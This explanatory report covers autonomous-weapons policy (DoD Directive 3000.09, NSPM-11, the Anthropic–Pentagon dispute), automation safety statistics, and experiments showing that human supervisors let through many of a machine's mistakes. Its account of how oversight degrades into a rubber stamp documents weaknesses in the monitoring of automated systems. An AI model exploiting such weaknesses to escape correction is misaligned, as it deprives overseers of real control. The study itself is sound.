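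The main US policy on automated weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It sets requirements for design, testing and approval. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters at its release that it doesn't ban any particular weapon.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This includes weapons with a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks can be such a group, but a model of tank can't, so a drone ordered to attack any tank of one model would be autonomous.

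Some homing missiles lock onto a target only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make it likely only the chosen targets will be in view when the missile's seeker turns on. This classification therefore depends on crews following those tactics, which nothing in the missile enforces.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several design rules support this:

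- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match what the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing.
- The people who authorise or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

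The text doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security reports that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the circumstances. Nobody has to approve each attack, so a commander might exercise the required judgment an hour beforehand, when deciding to send a weapon into an area that seems to contain only enemy vehicles.

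Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said in June 2026 that, under the department's directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes a weapon without a human in the loop.

The testing rules resemble functional safety in some ways. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must check that the safety features still work. As with safety integrity levels, the standard of testing rises with the harm a mistake could do.

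But the directive sets no numerical target like the one in aviation. Instead, it requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations as well as malfunctions, which makes a meaningful number hard to set. A failure rate that testers measured against last year's decoys may not hold against this year's. The directive also accepts some risk of "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things that commanders didn't mean to target, since eliminating that risk would mean never firing the weapon.

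### Which weapons need senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior US defence officials before formal development, and again before the forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. An approved weapon needs approval again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it in a different environment or against different targets.

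| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised, defending bases or crewed vehicles against fast or massed attack | No, if it targets only equipment |
| Supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels | No, if it targets only equipment |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-kinetic force | No, if it targets only equipment |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

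The exemption for fast or massed attack exists because approving each shot may take too long. Suppose a ship detects ten missiles 15 kilometres away, each flying at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in 50 seconds, so an operator who had to approve ten shots would have five seconds for each. The directive's design and testing rules still apply to exempt systems, and the operator must still be able to intervene before the system does unacceptable damage. But in a fast attack, the operator has no more time to stop a mistaken shot than they would have had to approve it.

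The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". Congress has since legislated on such waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09" in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and any automated system that isn't a weapon. Software that recommends targets to a person can therefore influence an attack without going through the review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating AI software that selects targets as a weapon system. Even without AI, a person who approves a target relies on records that may be wrong. Outdated data reportedly contributed to the mistaken US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which a later section covers.

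The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how well the review works, or even whether it rejects any proposals. Like the auditors at Buncefield, a reader of the directive can see the procedures but not whether anyone follows them.

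### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders faster adoption of AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of the directive every year after that.

The January 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version as of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline for revising it. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publishing it, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the limits have become looser or tighter.

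The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that their AI systems are reliable and controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it. These two aims conflict if the barrier to deployment is a slow test.

Gallego asked in his letter how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in host countries, and whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that enemies would provoke incidents. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons on or passing through their territory. He wanted answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS he had received none. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and has since left the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, though he also wanted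 Congress to protect the human role by law.

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would do some of this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by revising its own policy. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The aviation industry has long learned from such records, and they would give Congress evidence it now lacks.

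The bill would also forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not in choosing targets for one. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Like the directive, the bill doesn't specify how much human judgment is appropriate. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

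Hegseth then announced on 30 September plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act.

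The memo describes the command's mission as building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. This mission doesn't by itself give any weapon more autonomy. The directive already requires combatant commanders to use weapons only as approved, and a single headquarters could make that requirement easier to enforce. But a commander with this mission will also feel pressure when testing and review cause delays.

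### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon has also resisted limits that a supplier wanted to impose. Anthropic makes Claude, a general-purpose AI model that US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

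In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. At a February meeting he told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it.

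Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He didn't reject such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He wrote that the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. With surveillance, by contrast, he objected to the use itself.

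On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since ruled differently under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Writing on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive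 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Neither ruling settles how much autonomy a weapon may have. According to DW, a Pentagon spokesman said during the dispute that the military didn't want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department's stated intentions were close to Anthropic's terms, but it wouldn't let a supplier bind it to those terms.

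NSPM-11 later turned this position into general policy. National security agencies must now make sure that no company can disable an AI system that their missions depend on, or change it without the government's approval. The military reason is sound, since a supplier that could switch off a system in battle would be a serious vulnerability. But the policy also leaves fewer limits in suppliers' contracts, which commanders can't waive when they become inconvenient.

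### Soviet plans for automatic retaliation

During the Cold War, Soviet planners feared that an American first strike would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. They built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009). The leadership would activate Perimeter in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the links to the high command failed, the authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they decided to fire, rockets would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles.

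Hoffman reports that the planners also considered a fully automatic version without the duty officers and rejected it. This is good evidence of restraint, because they had a strong motive to automate and still kept a person in the loop. But the officers might not have been much of a check, because they would have had little time and no contact with their superiors, and all their instruments would have indicated that their country was under attack. A single nuclear explosion near a command post, even an accidental one, could also have produced both warning signs at once by triggering the sensors and cutting communications.

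Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that automating part of the launch process made war less likely. He reasoned that leaders who expected retaliation even after their own deaths were under less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Some nuclear warnings were false alarms, as a later section describes. Whether or not Yarynich was right, the planners accepted an avoidable risk of mistaken retaliation because they feared failing to retaliate.

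### Drones that lose their radio link

In the war in Ukraine, jamming gives both sides a reason to automate their drones. A pilot controls an ordinary drone by radio, and an enemy jammer can cut the link just before the drone reaches its target. With automatic final guidance, the pilot marks a target on the video image and software steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, pilots chose the final targets but the drones could continue without a signal, according to Just Security.

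Such a drone is still semi-autonomous under the US definitions. The pilot can no longer call off the attack after the link fails, but a drone flying at 30 metres a second that loses its link 20 seconds before impact has only 600 metres left to fly. Armed forces have accepted homing missiles for decades, even though the operator cannot call off the attack at any point after launch.

The Russian V2U drone is a better counterexample. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous, but Ukraine has reasons to portray its enemy's weapons as reckless, and the drone's capabilities don't show how often Russian commanders let it choose targets. The evidence from Libya is also uncertain. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons there, including the Turkish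 Kargu-2 drone, but the manufacturer disputes that the Kargu-2 operated autonomously.

Some forces give their drones less autonomy than the technology allows. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire attack by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to approve each strike. This is the manufacturer's own account. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous offensive weapons, but it also found no Pentagon statement ruling it out.

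An army can keep control of its drones despite jamming. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and is immune to radio jamming. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so a drone that chooses its own targets is most tempting for long flights behind enemy lines. Such a drone is unlikely to hit its own side's troops there, so the commander has much less reason to restrain it. Civilians on the enemy's side are most at risk from its mistakes, and they have no influence over its limits.

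## What the injury and accident figures show

Armed forces publish little about how often their automated weapons hit the wrong target. Factories, warehouses, airlines and one robotaxi company offer better figures on whether automation makes people safer when organisations keep it within limits. Most show lower average rates of serious harm, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

### Deaths involving industrial robots

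In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the US census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each record to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years, about 1.6 a year. By comparison, 5,283 people died of work injuries in the United States in 2023, according to Facilities Management Advisor.

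In 34 of the 41 cases the robot was stationary, and in 32 it hit or caught the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A fence protects people only while they stay outside it, and a jam gives someone a reason to go in. Their safety then depends on following the rule to cut the robot's power and lock it off first. In the first robot death that US government safety researchers investigated, in 1984, the worker had entered a die-casting robot's cell without doing this.

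Layne thinks his search probably missed some deaths, because it depended on what officials had written in each record. *Robot safety works both ways*, published by Business Insurance, reports that researchers at the same government institute had earlier counted 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, a shorter period. Both totals are small, but neither can be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many people worked near robots. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories added robots at roughly that pace, deaths per robot fell substantially.

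### Injuries in places with more robots

A count of deaths involving robots leaves out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work. In *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) therefore compared overall work injuries across US commuting zones (local labour markets) with different levels of exposure to industrial robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year.

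Places with many robots also differ in other ways that could affect injuries. A declining factory town, for example, might have fewer injuries because its plants are less busy. A result in an earlier version of the paper by Gihleb and colleagues makes this explanation less likely. Injuries fell by 28% in manufacturing but not in sectors less exposed to robots. A general local slump would probably have reduced injuries in those sectors too.

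Robots might also lower the injury rate by eliminating the most dangerous jobs, without making any remaining job safer. The German half of the study helps test this possibility because it followed the same people over time. When their exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, the physical intensity of their jobs fell by 4% and disability fell by 5%. Luo and colleagues report on VoxDev that robots also improved workplace safety in Chinese cities.

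American areas with more robots also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. Job losses are a plausible reason. The German data showed no significant effect on mental health. A factory's injury log doesn't include drug and alcohol deaths in the surrounding town, so it can miss worsening health there even as the plant becomes safer.

### Amazon's warehouses

At Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines do much of the heavy lifting and walking, and people pick the items. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found 40% fewer severe injuries at these sites than at Amazon's traditional warehouses, but 77% more non-severe ones. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, made people miss work. People with non-severe injuries, such as sprains, did not miss work but often moved to lighter duties. An earlier version of the study covered more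 than 140 sites from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) attributes at least part of the rise in minor injuries to faster work. It reports that some workers at robotic sites had to pick items two to three times as fast as workers elsewhere. If a worker goes from 100 items an hour to 250, and the robots cut the risk of a strain by 29% per item, the worker's risk per hour would be 0.71 × 2.5, or about 1.77 times what it was. That matches the 77% increase, even though each pick is safer. Severe injuries can still fall, because many of them come from the lifting and walking that the robots now do. Minor injuries rose most sharply in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, which also suggests that pace matters.

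These injuries can happen without a robot malfunctioning or exceeding its limits, and managers set the pace of work. According to a December 2024 report by the US Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's leaders changed the goal of an internal project from reducing injuries to maximising productivity without increasing injuries. A company that tracks only lost workdays would also consider the robotic sites a success.

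Earlier investigations had found robotic sites more dangerous overall. The news organisation Reveal, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces, found higher rates of serious injury at robotic sites in every year from 2016 to 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's figures for 2019, which put the rate at 7.9 per 100 workers, more than 54% higher than at other Amazon sites. The disagreement is partly due to differing definitions. Reveal counted an injury as serious if it led to days off or restricted duties, which includes many of the injuries that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. On their figures, total injuries fall with robotics only if severe injuries outnumber minor ones by nearly two to one at traditional sites.

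Amazon also chose which warehouses to automate. If it put robots in newer or busier buildings, or hired less experienced people there, some of the difference in either direction may not be caused by the robots.

### Airliners by generation

Aviation has the longest record. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations by technology and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. The first two generations now fly too little for a current rate to be calculated, so the table shows their last available rates.

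| Generation | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early autopilots | 2.45 (around 1981) |
| 2 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (around 2008) |
| 3 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

Comparing the first row with the last mixes the effect of automation with that of forty years of improvements in training, regulation and safety culture, which Airbus also credits. Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer because their rates cover the same ten years. Generation 4 aircraft still have about a third of the accident rate of generation 3, although airlines that can afford the newer aircraft may also spend more on training and maintenance.

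The kinds of accident that declined are better evidence for the technology. In a fourth-generation jet, the computers block the pilot's commands if they would take the aircraft outside a safe range of speeds and angles. Fatal loss-of-control accidents, which these limits should prevent, are 91% rarer in generation 4 than in generation 3. Crashes of working aircraft into the ground were 87% rarer in generation 3 than in generation 2, which mostly lacked the newer navigation displays and terrain warnings.

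Aviation's billion-hour target derives from a limit of 10⁻⁷ catastrophic failures an hour across all of an aircraft's systems. If an average flight lasts two hours, fourth-generation aircraft in service have had about 2 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents an hour from all causes, which is well within that limit.

Airbus has an interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It counts the Boeing 737 MAX as generation 3, so the two crashes involving that aircraft's new automated system raise the older generation's rate. It also leaves out the June 2025 Boeing 787 crash, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet determined the cause. If fourth-generation jets averaged 15 million flights a year over the decade, a rate of 0.04 represents only about six accidents, and adding the 787 crash would raise the rate to nearly 0.05.

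### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and takes its human crash rates from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

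Comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers is difficult because Waymo had to report even trivial bumps until the federal rules changed in June 2025, while human drivers fail to report more than half of all crashes and about a third of those causing injury. Waymo's researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read every crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

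IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than that of human drivers. The reduction for all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher than the human one. Two methods agree, including one from outside the company, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come only from how people count crashes. But IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage.

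The human drivers in both studies include drunk and exhausted ones, so the results don't show that Waymo is safer than an alert driver in a new car. Neither study covers motorways. The results also apply only to Waymo, because its competitors don't publish their mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, a rival that later shut down its robotaxis, but couldn't calculate a crash rate without mileage data.

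### What a clean record can rule out

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the period they studied. To see how much that proves, suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year and the years are independent. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%, since a larger p would make the clean record even less likely:

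(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 30 clean years, the yearly risk could still be as high as about one in ten. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone isn't enough to show that. By the same rule, it would take three billion clean flight hours to show that an aircraft system meets the billion-hour target.

Waymo's 50 million miles without a death give an upper bound of 3/50,000,000, or 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The American rate for human drivers is about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). So the record was consistent with a fatal crash rate more than four times the human one, even though Waymo had far fewer crashes of other kinds. Waymo would need about 240 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to the human rate.

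Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. By its figures, they had about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but the headline figure doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries.

The petrol tank from the earlier example overflows about once in 10,000 years with separate sensors and about once in 900 years with a shared sensor. Even with the shared sensor, it has a 97% chance of going 30 years without an overflow, so a site manager can't tell from a clean history which kind of tank the site has. Pooling records from many sites helps, since a thousand similar tanks provide 3,000 tank-years of data in three years. But the pooled rate is an average, so one badly maintained depot may not show up in it, and the tanks are not independent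 if they all share a defective part.

Injury statistics leave out near misses, which would provide more information because they happen more often than disasters. At Buncefield the gauge stuck 14 times in just over three months without hurting anyone. Records of injuries can also lack detail. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which analyses severe injuries that US employers reported, calls for more structured and detailed accounts of what happened.

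### Fewer injuries and a larger disaster

An accident rate counts a minor accident the same as a catastrophe. In 2025 the airline industry's accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights, but deaths rose from 244 to 394, according to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Two crashes caused the increase. One year's figures are mostly chance, but accident rates and deaths can move in opposite directions for much longer when large accidents are rarer.

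Suppose an industry automates, and this reduces deaths in small accidents but makes one very large accident more likely:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year in small accidents | 10 | 4 |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10.5 | 9 |

There is still a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of 30 years without the large accident, in which case the records would show a 60% fall in deaths and no sign that the risk of disaster had risen tenfold. On these numbers automation is still worth having, since expected deaths fall slightly. But if the large accident killed 2,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 12 a year to 24, and the injury records would look the same until the accident happened.

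Automation can shift risk by replacing many separate mistakes with a few shared ones. Human drivers lose concentration separately, but the cars in a robotaxi fleet run common software, so a bad update could introduce the same fault into every car within days. Crash rates from earlier versions wouldn't reveal that fault. In a process plant, automation can reduce injuries simply because fewer people work near the equipment. If the company then uses the automation to run larger tanks or faster flows, an explosion could do more harm to the neighbours, and a workplace injury rate excludes them.

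## Whether a human supervisor is a real limit

Organisations often make a person the last safeguard on an automated system. For example, an operator responds to the alarm on a petrol tank, and US policy expects someone to be able to stop a supervised weapon. How much protection this person adds depends on how often they fail. HSE assumes that an operator fails to deal with an alarm about 1 time in 10. In experiments, people supervising automation have let through from under a tenth to well over half of its mistakes.

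### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the work they can specify in advance, which is mostly routine, and leave people whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, including emergencies. Operators then have to handle those emergencies without the routine work that kept them in practice.

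An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, but one who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from the corrections. Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who has to step in suddenly doesn't have time to do this.

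Even watching for trouble is difficult. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Plants therefore use alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without thinking about them.

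If a company installed a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, a human supervisor can't check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge called this an impossible task.

Better automation gives its supervisors less practice. Suppose an operator works 1,800 hours a year and an automatic controller fails once every 900 hours. The operator deals with two failures a year and, being in practice, misses only 1 in 10, so a failure goes uncorrected once every 9,000 hours. Engineers then make the controller ten times more reliable. The operator now sees a failure only once every five years and, with so little practice, misses half of them, so a failure goes uncorrected once every 18,000 hours. The plant is twice as safe as before, rather than ten times as safe. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated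 systems may need the most spending on operator training.

### Experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a direct test in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka's 1998 report to NASA describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that each required a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid stayed silent for 6 of the events and gave a false instruction on another 6.

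Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it. But the group with the aid still did better overall:

| Correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83 | 72 |
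| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong | 6 | 12 |
| All 100 events | 89 | 84 |

On these figures, each failure by the aid hurt the students about four times as much as each success helped them. An aid that failed on more than about one event in five would have left them worse off, assuming they still relied on it as much.

On average, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time. The actual figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain these mistakes. Students who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

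A second experiment in Skitka's report tested possible remedies on 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. Neither did telling people they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching people about automation bias reduced the average number of false instructions they followed from 3.8 out of 6 to 2.6, but they still missed as many unannounced events.

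Pilots make similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had five other indicators to check. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

Experienced people are less likely to accept an automated system's mistakes, but they still accept some. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had first built up trust with ten correct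 suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't predict error rates in a hospital. In a 2025 trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training could consult ChatGPT on invented cases. Those who received deliberately flawed advice still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician.

Laboratory results may still exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that had looked for automation bias. Many of those that found it had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake, while all four that found none had used experts on tasks from their own work. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less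 likely to fix a wrong label if fixing it took extra work.

### Telling friend from enemy

Some of the best military evidence comes from a task like an air defence crew's. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

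People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But people sometimes changed a wrong answer to a right one, so a lower rate isn't always better.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier pictures, where a careful person could see that the advice was wrong. After adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice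 as often when they were told the source of the advice was well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. Judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include cases where the advice matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

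Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the two surveys were three years apart and cadets differ from other students in many ways. Nobody in either survey was tired, frightened or responsible for a real missile.

Even the public did far better than Skitka's students, who followed false instructions 65% of the time. The tasks differ, but one likely reason is that people in the aircraft surveys had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which answering first reduced over-reliance, although people preferred designs that didn't require it. The difference in error rates matters for safety because a supervisor who lets through 8% of a machine's mistakes makes the system about twelve times safer than the machine alone, while one who lets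 through 65% removes only about a third of the mistakes.

### Laws that rely on human oversight

Many laws treat a human check as a safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the EU's data protection law, which provides for human intervention in some automated decisions, and the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people can't do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a poor system on the grounds that an official will review its output, and later blame the official for its mistakes. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* summarises Green's point as a claim that such oversight works as a rubber stamp. Green proposed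 requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm.

His criticism applies most strongly to rules that only require a person to be involved. The AI Act goes further by requiring that overseers can disregard or reverse a system's output and that they remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a police list, it generally requires two people to verify a match separately. Skitka's results suggest that separate verification is important, since pairs who shared a screen caught no more errors than people working alone. They also suggest that awareness of the bias helps people catch false instructions but not events the machine fails to report.

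Oversight can also fail because people ignore the machine's recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions when they began receiving recommendations from a risk-assessment tool, but gradually returned to their old habits.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on it for more than 35 years, described its record in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Crews can run Patriot in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop.

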